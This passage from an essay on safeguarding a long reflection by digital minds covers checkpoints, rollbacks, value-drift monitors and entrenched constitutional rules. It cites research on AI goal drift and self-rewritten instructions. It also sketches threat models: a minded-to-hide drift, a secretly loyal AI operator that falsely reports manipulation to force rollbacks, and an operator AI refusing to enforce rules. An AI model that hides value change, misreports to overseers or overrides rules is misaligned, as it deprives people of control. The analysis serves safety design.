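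*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of pressure toward a rival goal with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models did better than older ones, all showing essentially no drift over 30 rounds.

Another way to monitor a model is to measure its internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, including pirates and ghosts. They compared the models' internal activity in these roles with their activity as an ordinary assistant, which gave them a scale for how far a model had moved from its usual character. They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions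 about AI. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request.

Most of this movement depended on the latest message rather than on the model's earlier position, so changing the subject might sometimes work as well as a rollback. Lu and colleagues also tried holding the models' internal activity within its normal range, which cut harmful answers to prompts designed to exploit role-play by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. But questions about the models' own inner processes were among the strongest causes of movement, and a mind like Nadia could hardly reflect on her values without asking such questions. A limit tight enough to keep her in character might also prevent her from changing her mind.

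### What models do when they reconsider their values

A few experiments come closer to reflection by letting models revise their own instructions. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty set of standing instructions and the tools to write, test and replace them. Some were free to do as they liked, and others had to make themselves happier or better. Across 54 runs, every model's instructions commonly included honesty, clarity and curiosity from the first version on. But in 22 runs, a later version dropped the vocabulary of at least one of four values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty.

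Some of those losses may have been only changes in wording. One Claude model cut its instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A monitor that checked for the word "helpful" would have raised an alarm, even though the model may have behaved the same.

Stroganov therefore also compared behavior. The same model answered a question under its old instructions and again under its new ones, and a judge chose the better answer without knowing which was which. The judge then saw the pair in reverse order, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same. GPT-4o had rewritten its instructions a hundred times in one run, describing the changes as improvements, but in 20 comparisons the judge found no reliable difference. GPT-5.1's new instructions gave worse answers in 8 of 18 comparisons and better ones in 3. In 631 notes about their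 revisions, no model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Nadia's account of her progress could be just as unreliable, and the organizers could check it with similar blind comparisons.

A rollback can also restore values while keeping knowledge. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had AI agents improve a program over 15 sessions. Each agent kept its code and notes between sessions, but the researchers restored its original value statement, which might favor bold changes or cautious ones, before each session. In a variation on one programming problem, they let the agents revise these statements. The performance gap between agents with different values shrank about threefold, as agents with the best-performing values did worse and those with the worst did better. Most of the revised statements narrowed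 to the task and grew to several times their original length.

This is a small-scale example of values changing to suit the work at hand, and of a reset that prevents it. However, these values were about how to write code, and the researchers could store them in a separate file. If human values are tangled up with beliefs, as Carlsmith thinks, Nadia has no separate store of values to reset.

Some changes of value are reasonable. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked two older models to choose between pairs of cards in the game Dominion. Sometimes a model preferred card A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the researchers pointed out the cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 chose to do so every time, under six wordings, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did not. If more capable models are more inclined to repair inconsistencies, a monitor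 that treats every change as drift will roll back more good reasoning as models improve.

### What the restored mind may read

Knowing something about her earlier mistake would help the restored Nadia avoid it. But reading the diary from the abandoned branch might lead her to repeat the mistake, because it would present, in her own words, the reasoning that had convinced her.

Menon and colleagues tested something similar by giving newer models the full record of a simulation in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asking them to take over for ten rounds. Several models that had resisted the pressure when they started fresh now continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. After a longer record in which the goal had changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did. Other models often recognized the right goal and put new money into the right stocks,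 but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers changed a model's instructions after 15 rounds to give it the opposite goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal, while the version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. These results are a reason not to give Nadia the whole record, although the test used simple trading goals and a person who reads an old diary can treat it as a warning.

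A safer message would describe what happened to her without repeating the arguments. Someone who has not read the diary could write, "After you joined a certain study group, you cut off all your friends." Nadia could then avoid the group or join it more carefully. But the writer could use the message to steer her away from a view they disliked, so she should be able to ask independent reviewers who have seen the record whether the warning is fair.

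### What a rollback cannot bring back

While the organizers were deciding whether to restore Nadia, other people were reading her essays. She may return to a city full of her followers, who know which arguments persuade her and could convert her again within a week. If her whole community were digital, the organizers could restore everyone at once, but they would erase many lives to correct one person's mistake. Anyone outside who had talked with the community would also still remember what they had heard.

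The culture may also change the people in charge. If the organizers drift along with Nadia, they will see nothing wrong and never use the checkpoint. They could save monitors at the beginning and later wake fresh copies to inspect her. But these monitors, like an earlier self acting as judge, might mistake real progress for corruption.

The chance of making that mistake at least once grows with every review. If a good run has a 10 percent chance of failing each annual test, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing 20 in a row (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Reviewers will probably reject surprising discoveries more often than familiar opinions. The organizers can limit the loss by pausing and storing the rejected branch so that later reviewers can reopen the case. They could also let it continue without any power over others while the restored Nadia starts again. Either would be better than deleting the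 branch, because no other mind knows why it changed.

### Whether ending a branch harms someone

Whether deletion kills someone depends partly on what makes a person the same over time. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions that carry over. On that view, if Nadia is restored from last night's copy, she loses one day. Shulman cites Hanson, who compares this to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing. Restoring her from a copy made 64 years ago would destroy far more, including friendships that the restored Nadia has never had.

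Philosophers disagree about the underlying question. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey's question was easier than Nadia's, because the copy in the survey remembers everything up to the moment of destruction.

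Some people might consent to deletion anyway, as a soldier may agree to die for a country. But if the organizers admit only minds that are willing to be deleted, everyone in the reflection will have unusual views about the value of their own lives, which could bias their conclusions about the value of other people's lives. Consent given at the start is also weaker after 64 years, because the person facing deletion may no longer agree.

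Deletion also makes monitoring harder. If Nadia knows the organizers will erase her when her values change, she has a strong reason to hide the change, and the versions of her that hide it best will tend to survive the rollbacks. If the organizers promised her a decent retirement instead, she would have less to fear from answering honestly.

Retirement need not cost much. In *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand retired Nadias at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about as much as one at full speed. Each retired Nadia would experience one day while almost three years passed outside. She would need friends who lived at the same pace, and she could ask for another hearing only if someone outside was willing to wait while she spoke at that speed.

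## Fixing and amending the rules of the process

Nadia's organizers may publish a limit on rollbacks before she begins, but someone will eventually want to change it. If a simple majority can rewrite the rules of a reflection at any meeting, a majority that has drifted can scrap the limit, dismiss the independent reviewers and declare its favorite questions closed. But if nobody can rewrite the rules, the founders' mistakes will last as long as the reflection does. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. Entrenchment reduces the risk from a drifting majority but increases the risk of keeping a mistaken rule.

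National constitutions have faced both the danger of allowing amendments and the danger of forbidding them. In March 1933 Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself. The Nazis had kept the Communist deputies away, and stormtroopers lined the hall, but the act still received the two-thirds vote that the constitution required for an amendment. In March 1861 the US Congress tried to prevent a civil war by approving an amendment that would have stopped any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, the Constitution would have contained a permanent barrier to abolishing slavery, which Americans did by amendment in 1865.

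### Steps that are hard to take back

Yudkowsky worried that some rules about rule-making are much easier to adopt than to remove. His example is a requirement to compromise on every change, which would also apply to dropping the requirement. Anyone who benefits from it has little reason to agree. In a council of 100 that decides by majority, 51 members could vote to require unanimity, but going back would take all 100. Polish nobles had such a rule for more than a century, under which any one deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel its decisions. The nobles abolished this veto in 1791, in a special kind of parliament where it did not apply.

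Yudkowsky would therefore require compromise on ordinary rules but let a side that wins strongly enough rewrite the rules for making rules. He also wants the starting procedure to have no irreversible steps. By contrast, most constitutions protect the amendment procedure at least as well as everything else, since whoever controls it can change the rest. Yudkowsky was designing the first stage of CEV, so he mainly feared that the programmers' errors would become permanent. But over centuries, a majority that has drifted could win just as strongly as one that has learned something. His argument works best early on, when the founders know least about which rules work and few people have had time to drift. The organizers could let a simple majority rewrite everything for the first 30 years and then raise the threshold.

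Raising a voting threshold can be hard to reverse, as a recent change in Sweden shows. The country's parliament, the Riksdag, explains that it amends the constitution by voting twice, with an election in between. An ordinary majority has been enough each time. In November 2026 it gave final approval to a rule requiring two-thirds of all members to support a change at the second vote, as announced in its *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). The rule is meant to protect democracy and the courts, but Sweden needed only ordinary majorities to adopt it and will need two-thirds to repeal it. A reflection could avoid this imbalance by requiring any proposal to raise a threshold to meet the threshold it proposes, so that only a unanimous council could adopt a unanimity rule.

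### Whether a rule can authorize its own replacement

Sweden used its amendment procedure to amend that same procedure. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this was logically impossible. The philosopher Peter Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, examines Ross's argument, which treats a legal change as a deduction. Suppose a council's Rule A makes a change valid if and only if two-thirds of the members approve it. Two-thirds then approve Rule B, which requires three-quarters instead. The deduction runs:

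1. A change is valid if and only if two-thirds approve it (Rule A).
2. Two-thirds approved Rule B.
3. Therefore Rule B is valid, and a change is valid if and only if three-quarters approve it.

A later proposal with 70 percent support would be valid under the first line but invalid under the third. The conclusion contradicts a premise, which can't happen in a valid argument with consistent premises.

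As Suber explains in *Self-Application*, Ross was not satisfied by the obvious reply that Rule A stops applying when Rule B begins. He objected that Rule B gets its authority only from Rule A, so the argument for Rule B has to keep Rule A as a premise even though its conclusion abolishes Rule A. He therefore supposed an unwritten higher rule that requires people to obey the current procedure until it is used to choose a successor. But nobody could amend this higher rule, because there is no rule above it.

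The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between "continuing" and "self-embracing" power, which seems to help. A parliament with continuing power can pass any law except one that limits later parliaments, while one with self-embracing power can also give up some of its power forever. On this view, whether a council can permanently close a question depends on which power it has. Suber finds the distinction useful but doesn't think it removes the contradiction. If a rule permits people to replace it with an incompatible one, the replacement is lawful but the two rules are still incompatible.

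Suber answers that law can tolerate the contradiction, because a law is valid when citizens and officials accept it as law. By 1990, 47 of the 50 US states had amended their own amendment clauses, and no court had struck down any of those changes. Ross's view also implies that no legal system could begin, since its first rule would need an earlier rule to authorize it.

If Suber is right, founders cannot make a rule immutable by calling it immutable, because a later generation can accept its repeal. Later generations could therefore fix the founders' mistakes, but they could also remove the founders' safeguards, and no wording would protect dissenters once hardly anyone wanted to protect them.

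However, Suber's argument assumes that people enforce the law. MacAskill gives the example of an AI trained to enforce a constitution and regularly checked against its original version. Such an AI might keep enforcing a rule that everyone else had rejected, which could make the rule immutable in practice. The organizers would therefore need to have it enforce the amendment procedure too, and let people replace it through that procedure. Yudkowsky wanted a similar safeguard in CEV. If the AI predicted that people would not want it to act on their predicted wishes, it would replace itself with something they did want or shut down. This protects people from the programmers' moral mistakes, but only if the AI's predictions are accurate.

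### Supermajorities and repeated votes

Article V of the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that studies agree that this is difficult. Thirteen states can block an amendment, and the 13 least populous have less than 5 percent of the population. A high threshold stops a narrow majority from seizing control, but it also lets a small minority keep a bad rule.

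Requiring a supermajority to amend the rules only delays the effect of steady drift. In the earlier example of a group that starts out evenly divided and loses 5 percent of its doubters every decade, believers would make up two-thirds of the group after about 135 years and three-quarters after about 214. Even 214 years, a long time for a country, is only about 2 percent of a ten-thousand-year reflection.

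Another device is to require an election between the proposal of an amendment and its approval. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes a procedure that dates from 1814, in which a member of one parliament proposes an amendment and two-thirds of the next parliament must approve it. This gives voters a chance to remove the people who wanted the change before it takes effect.

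Requiring a proposal to win repeated votes is a good way to filter out panics and fashions, provided the votes are far enough apart for a panic to end. Suppose a temporary majority has a 50 percent chance of surviving from one vote to the next, while a lasting shift in opinion has a 95 percent chance. If a proposal must win two further votes after the first, 25 percent of temporary majorities would get it through (0.5²), compared with about 90 percent of lasting shifts (0.95²). With five further votes, the figures would be about 3 and 77 percent.

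Repeated votes do not help distinguish lasting drift from lasting progress. If half of lasting shifts are drift, half of the lasting shifts that pass will still be drift, however many votes the organizers require. Requiring more votes would also delay urgent reforms.

Proposals may need deadlines as well. Article V of the US Constitution sets none, and the states finished ratifying the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, more than two centuries after Congress proposed it. Without a deadline, participants in a long reflection could adopt a rule that never had majority support at any one time, by counting supporters from different centuries together.

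### Clauses that nobody may amend

Germany's Basic Law, its constitution since 1949, was a response to the Nazi seizure of power in 1933. Article 79(3) bars any amendment that affects certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy, or the division of the country into federal states, so even a two-thirds majority could not lawfully repeat that seizure.

Norway's constitution has an earlier and vaguer unamendable clause, which forbids amendments that would contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit". The vaguer such a clause is, the more its effect depends on who interprets it. In 1814 the constitution barred Jews from entering the kingdom, in the same article that made Lutheranism the state religion. A judge who thought a Lutheran monarchy was the spirit of the constitution could have called the ban unamendable. Parliament lifted it in 1851, and lifted a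 ban on Jesuits in 1956.

Precise clauses can protect the wrong thing. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment letting Congress ban the import of enslaved people. It still says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Both clauses were among the concessions that got the states to join, and the founders of a reflection may have to make similar ones.

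People can also get around an unamendable clause that does not protect itself by repealing the clause first and then the rule it protected. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not mention itself, although German legal scholars generally read it as if it did. Suber thinks people can change even a self-entrenched rule, meaning one that forbids its own amendment. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Replacing a constitution openly at least makes it clear to everyone that the old protections are at stake.

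Even if nobody amends the text, its meaning can change. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection allowed racially segregated trains. In 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregated public schools. This change was moral progress, but a reflection could lose a protection in the same way. If people came to believe that digital minds were not really persons, a permanent ban on torturing persons would no longer protect Nadia.

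### Expiry dates and scheduled review

Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that every constitution should expire, because the earth belongs to the living and the dead have no right to govern it. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that a constitution enforced for longer would rest on force instead of right. He thought the power to repeal laws was not a good enough substitute for expiry, because factions and corrupt legislators could block repeal.

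Madison replied the next February that a government that ended every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. People would form factions to fight over each new constitution, and the country might have no government at all if they failed to agree in time. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living owe them something. He also argued that people who could change a law and choose not to have tacitly consented to it.

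Both arguments are harder to apply to a long reflection. If digital minds never die, Jefferson's calculation would give their rules no expiry date, even though minds created later would have had no say in them. Madison's idea of tacit consent is weak where a small minority can block any change, because a rule may stay in force even when most people want to repeal it.

An expiry date also protects people only if someone independent decides on renewal. The Enabling Act was due to lapse after four years, but by then the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed it. Expiry dates are riskier for rules that protect dissenters than for bans on discussion. If a ban on discussing some dangerous idea lapses, people can examine the idea again and restore the ban if they still want it, but dissenters who lose a rule against persecuting them may not be free to argue for its return.

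Scheduled review avoids Madison's gap by leaving the old rules in force until people agree on new ones. Jefferson recommended something similar in 1816, a chance to revise the constitution every 19 or 20 years. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 about 83 percent of those who answered said no. Such reviews could become a formality. To help later reviewers, the founders of a reflection could record why they adopted each rule and what evidence would have changed their minds.

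### How long constitutions last

Constitutions rarely last as long as a human life. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average, and the paper estimates that only 19 percent would reach age 50. The risk of replacement was highest at around 10 and 35 years.

A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if courts could interpret them or, in democracies, if the public had ratified them. Ginsburg and Melton report 316 amendments to Norway's constitution in two centuries, which turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and gradually extended the vote to all adults.

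According to Elkins and colleagues, flexibility helps constitutions last mainly because an ambitious ruler who cannot amend an inconvenient rule may throw out the whole constitution. Getúlio Vargas did this in Brazil in 1937, when a term limit would have kept him from running again. Between 1994 and 2004, presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia had similar limits amended and left their constitutions in place. But the amendments that helped these constitutions survive also weakened a limit meant to restrain the president. A reflection could likewise keep its founding document for ten thousand years by amending away everything important in it, so survival is a poor measure of whether a safeguard has worked.

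Later researchers disagree about how much the written procedure matters. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. George Tsebelis, in *Changing the Rules*, uses evidence from more than 100 democracies to argue that the rules do matter. He finds that strict rules keep amendments rare, while loose rules allow frequent amendments, which happen only if politicians want change. He also objects that if a country copies its old amendment rule into its new constitution, Ginsburg and Melton's measure may reflect the rule as much as the culture.

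Tsebelis's explanation fits the earlier results fairly well, since a loose rule would have different effects in different countries. Whether or not he is right, founders who set a threshold cannot control the attitudes that will determine how people use it. The oldest constitution in the 2007 data had lasted less than 220 years, so nobody has evidence about rules that must work for millennia.

### Who is binding whom

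In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses at the mast. On this view, a society that is thinking clearly binds itself against later moments of passion, as a person can. He took much of this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). A society is not one person, and the people who write constitutions usually want to bind others, such as their rivals or later generations. They also tend to write them during crises, when they may be no calmer than the people they hope to restrain.

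Myanmar's 2008 constitution shows what Elster had in mind. Ginsburg and Melton note that amendments need the support of 75 percent of the legislature and, for certain clauses, a referendum. The army, which had overseen the drafting, reserved a quarter of the seats for itself, so it could block any amendment and constrain others without constraining itself.

Elster's revision weakens the claim that people in a long reflection have consented to its rules. The founders may sincerely fear that their own values will drift, but most of the people they bind will be strangers who have not yet been born or created. The rules will also affect the founders and their opponents differently. One simple test of a rule is whether the founders would still want it if they expected to be in the minority. The army's reserved seats would fail, but a right to criticize the government would pass.

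### Which rules have the strongest claim to protection

A rule is a good candidate for entrenchment if it helps people find and correct mistakes in all the other rules. The right to reopen questions fits this best. A founder who entrenches it assumes only that someone may have made a mistake, whereas entrenching a moral conclusion, such as a duty to maximize happiness, relies on that conclusion being correct.

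For example, any 5 percent of participants could demand a new hearing on a closed question, at most once every 25 years. The existing answer would stay in force during the hearing, so people could debate slavery again without letting anyone own slaves in the meantime. However, a determined minority could waste a great deal of time, and each new hearing on a trap could expose more people to it. The organizers could limit the audience for such a hearing, but banning it entirely would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake the organizers had made about the idea.

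A majority that had drifted could try to repeal the right first and then close whatever questions it liked. The organizers could make repeal difficult and easy to reverse. Repeal might require the support of three-quarters of the participants in each of three votes over a century, while restoring the right would require only a simple majority in one vote. This would still fail if almost everyone drifted the same way and nobody wanted the right back.

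The right to a new hearing does little without a few other rules. People must be able to criticize the accepted answer without punishment and read the records of how others reached it. Irreversible actions also need a higher threshold than ordinary decisions, because a new hearing may come too late to stop them, as it would if ships sent to settle a galaxy were already out of reach.

Most procedural details should be easy to change. Elkins and colleagues point out that 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railroads and the telegraph. The founders of a reflection might be just as tempted to entrench a list of approved AI models or the ideal length of a session.

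Keeping the protected list short also makes it easier for people to enforce. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution restrains a ruler partly by helping citizens agree on what counts as a violation, so that each can expect others to join a protest. People can agree only if they know the rules and can tell when someone has broken them. A rule that entitles them to a new hearing after 25 years gives them a date on which to object, unlike a duty to respect "the spirit of open inquiry".

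## Combining the safeguards in one process

The safeguards depend on one another. For example, a right to a new hearing does little good if someone has altered the records or if the values of the people who grant hearings have drifted. The process below is an invented example of how the safeguards might interact. Nobody has proposed it as a whole, and its numbers are illustrative.

### One cycle of 25 years

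Ten communities of digital minds reflect separately for a thousand years, in 40 cycles of 25 years. One consists of Quakers and another of secular philosophers. Before the reflection begins, the founders save a copy of every participant and record long interviews about what each one values. They also entrench four rules. Anyone may criticize accepted answers, and anyone may read the records. Any 5 percent of participants may demand a new hearing on a closed question once per cycle. Irreversible actions need the consent of nine of the ten communities.

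Each cycle then runs in this order:

1. For 20 years, the communities think separately. Volunteers may enhance their minds by one small step a year, while a randomly chosen half of them wait.
2. Every year, the operators save a checkpoint of each community and compare its members with the original interviews. A large difference starts a review. The operators roll the community back only if the reviewers find manipulation or damage.
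3. In year 20, each community seals its conclusions so that nobody can change them later.
4. Two screens from different teams examine the arguments that communities want to send to one another. Ten volunteers from varied backgrounds read whatever passes and live with it for a year.
5. Eight communities read and discuss the arguments that remain. The other two hear nothing until a later cycle.
6. In year 25, a panel of fresh copies of the original participants considers any proposal for irreversible action. It can forbid mass killing or a permanent loss of freedom. It can delay anything else until the next cycle, when the supporters may try again.

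The communities seal their conclusions before they exchange arguments, so any agreement among those conclusions is better evidence. The operators also save checkpoints before the exchange, so they can undo some of the damage if a trap gets through. The panel comes last because nobody can undo what follows its approval.

### Four cases

Suppose the philosophers' concern for outsiders falls by 1 percent a year. Nobody notices the yearly change, but after six years a comparison with the original interviews shows a drop of almost 6 percent. If the alarm is set at 5 percent, a review begins. The reviewers may find that a popular teacher has been mocking anyone who mentions outsiders. The operators then restore an earlier checkpoint, and the community loses up to six years of work.

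The test misses smaller changes and any drift in areas the interviews did not cover. The operators might be tempted to record new interviews every cycle to avoid repeatedly reviewing the same old changes. That would turn an anchored test into a chained one, which compares each cycle only with the one before. An undetected 5 percent loss per cycle could then leave only about 13 percent of the original concern after 40 cycles (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13).

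A trap would move faster. Suppose a Quaker theologian invents a creed that permanently converts 60 percent of the people who consider it. Separation confines it to one community at first, and the screens may stop it from leaving. If the screens fail, the ten volunteers read it. If the volunteers react independently, the chance that none converts is about one in ten thousand (0.4^10). The operators then hold the creed back and restore the Quakers to a checkpoint from before its invention.

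The drawbacks are that the same thing could happen to a great moral truth, and that the converted volunteers have to live apart from everyone else. A creed that takes five years to win people over would pass the one-year trial and reach seven more communities. The two communities that did not take part in the exchange would then be the best remaining comparison.

None of these safeguards help if their operator misuses them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar to describe how AI could help a small group seize power. An AI might be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, or have a secret loyalty that nobody can detect. Suppose a company uses an AI to manage the checkpoints, and the AI is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Whenever a community decides that the company has too much power, the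 AI reports signs of manipulation and restores the community to an earlier checkpoint. The restored participants don't remember their decision, and the monitors are watching them rather than the company.

The founders could instead require three of five independent institutions to approve each rollback, and have all five keep copies of the records. If each institution has a 10 percent chance of falling under hostile control during a cycle, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 percent. Even if new institutions take over every cycle, the chance of losing three or more in the same cycle at least once in 40 cycles is about 29 percent, compared with more than 98 percent for losing a single operator. Requiring three approvals would slow action in an emergency, such as when one community starts torturing people. If all five institutions relied on the same AI supplier, they could also fail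 together, which would bring back the original danger.

The safeguards do worst with a correct idea that horrifies the original participants. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, points out that people who found a moral truth abhorrent would have to want to overcome their reaction. Suppose the philosophers correctly conclude that wild predators cause so much suffering that people should give them contraceptives until every predatory species dies out. The interviews show that these philosophers have broken sharply with the love of nature they once expressed. The screens may wrongly flag the argument as a trap because it is so persuasive. The panel cannot forbid a plan that kills nobody, but delays it out of disgust for 25 years, during which billions of animals die painfully.

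The right to a new hearing allows more sound proposals to pass eventually, but also more bad ones. Suppose that in each full attempt, from the screens to the panel, a sound but shocking proposal has a one in five chance of passing and a bad one has a one in fifty chance. After ten attempts over 250 years, 89 percent of the sound proposals will have passed (1 − 0.8^10), but so will 18 percent of the bad ones (1 − 0.98^10).

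These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but fresh copies of the same disgusted people will probably refuse every time. The founders could limit the panel to three delays per proposal, so it could hold up a good idea for no more than 75 years. But people in communities that had drifted would then only have to wait out the delays.

### How the safeguards get in one another's way

Isolation makes agreement more informative, but it also keeps people from learning from one another. If the philosophers find a mistake in year 2 that all ten communities have made, the others may build on it for another two decades. The operators could share the correction at once, but later agreement on that point would be weaker evidence because the correction came from one source.

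One compromise is to share facts immediately and hold back moral arguments. This roughly matches Torges's distinction between "learning" (reaching more accurate beliefs) and "becoming" (changing what you value and how you decide). However, the two are hard to separate. Proof that fish suffer terribly would be a factual discovery, yet it might change a community's values more than any moral argument.

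Rollback conflicts with the right to read the records. The records of the philosophers' six lost years contain the teacher's speeches, which could win the philosophers over again, as Nadia's diary might have done to her. If the operators hide the speeches, they break an entrenched rule, and a captured operator could use the same excuse to hide its own misconduct. Representatives from another community could instead read everything on the philosophers' behalf. They could also pass on any real discovery from those years, but only after checking it with special care, because the people who made it were already drifting.

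Enhancement makes the panel less useful over time. A volunteer who takes one small step every year will have taken a thousand by the end, and the original participants may no longer understand her proposals. The screens have a similar problem, because enhanced participants could design traps that unenhanced screeners would miss. The screeners might therefore need to enhance themselves first, but then the people with the most power over what others hear would also be changing fastest.

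### The cost of delay

Every review and waiting period prolongs the time in which a war or a hostile AI could end the process. If the annual risk of such a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the communities have a 37 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years (0.999^1,000). Christiano estimates that waiting a thousand years would give up a millionth of the future's value, which is a tiny loss compared with that risk.

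Suppose that a careful thousand-year process would reach good values 60 percent of the time, and a hurried hundred-year process 40 percent of the time. If the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the hurried process has a 36 percent chance of surviving and ending well, and the careful one has a 22 percent chance. If the annual risk is 0.01 percent, the chances are 40 percent for the hurried process and 54 percent for the careful one. The slower process is better only if the world is already very safe, which supports Ord's view that existential security should come first.

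Rivals could also take advantage of the delay. Forethought calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which China could race ahead if the United States slowed its AI development. But each country would probably discover the other's cheating through spying and could respond in kind, which makes cooperation easier. Forethought also thinks most leaders would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because it could threaten their own positions.

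Running the communities faster would reduce the danger from outside threats, which depends mostly on calendar time. It would not reduce drift, which depends on how much the participants live through. At a thousand times human speed, digital minds could finish the entire process in a year. Supporters of reflection have also moved toward shorter timescales. According to Torges, MacAskill spoke in 2018 of 10,000 years of debate, and some people in the field now seriously consider that weeks or months might be enough.

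Torges objects that AI can help people learn faster but can't make them change faster. If an AI simulated you and reported that after enough reflection you would want to fill the world with a certain crystal, you still wouldn't want the crystal, because you wouldn't have gone through whatever would make you want it. Similarly, biological humans who wait a year for the ten communities to finish would receive the conclusions of people who had lived through a thousand years while they lived through only one. They could treat these conclusions as advice, but they would need much more time to come to hold the same values.

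This objection applies most strongly to handing over every decision. Humans could still use the fast communities to find factual mistakes, or to learn that a plan would lead to disaster. They could also make temporary decisions on the communities' advice and postpone irreversible ones until they had done their own reflection.

### Who operates the safeguards

A community running a thousand times faster than humans would live through a 25-year cycle in about nine days. Human operators could not review its annual checkpoints in time unless they paused it repeatedly, so the founders have to choose between speed and direct human supervision.

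A single powerful authority could at least act quickly. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says that many people who worry about existential risk favor concentrating power strongly, because otherwise any one of many groups might cause a catastrophe. He calls this "not an insane view" but disagrees, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflection. People who rise to total power are often unusually cruel, and once in power they no longer get the criticism from equals that might have improved their thinking. If a single authority running the reflection went off track, nobody else would have the power to replace it.

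MacAskill would rather have a coalition of democracies in charge of superintelligence than a single country. Any one country might become authoritarian, but he thinks all the members of a coalition are unlikely to, even if there are only five. If each of the five had an independent 30 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all of them would is about 0.2 percent, but the chance that at least one would is 83 percent. The coalition would therefore need a way to suspend a member. MacAskill also points out that each country would want the AI's constitution to forbid the AI from helping anyone stage a coup in another member state.

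Rival institutions can check one another, but they may act too slowly or agree not to challenge one another's mistakes. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar warns that people might fail to prevent an extreme concentration of power even though almost everyone would lose from it. Rival institutions could fail in the same way if each expected another to confront a corrupt operator.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for putting AI in charge because it could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than human leaders. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and are good at philosophy. The AIs should also be highly intelligent, have coherent preferences, be willing to revise their values, and have proved themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company. For a period,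 people should also make the most important decisions together with AI.

These are sensible requirements for an adviser, but willingness to revise its values could make an AI a poor operator. If the AI that manages the checkpoints came to accept the Quaker theologian's creed, it might refuse to undo the conversions because it would consider them moral progress. An operator should be able to report that a rule is mistaken, but it should keep enforcing the rule until people change it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a full handover would eventually give AIs control over the legal system, after which humans might have no lawful way to dismiss them.

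People are already debating whether to give AI ultimate control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, recently rejected the idea. Williams also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it, although the public is strongly opposed. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the optimistic versions leave people little room to determine their own future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes a handover, but thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a coalition of human operators could lose control once superintelligence arrives, so the reflection process would have to finish before then or prevent superintelligence from being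 built.

The founders could divide the work so that no operator has all the power. AI systems from several suppliers could watch the fast communities and pause one in an emergency. Any rollback or permanent restriction would still need approval from three of the five human institutions. A randomly selected assembly could appoint and dismiss the institutions.

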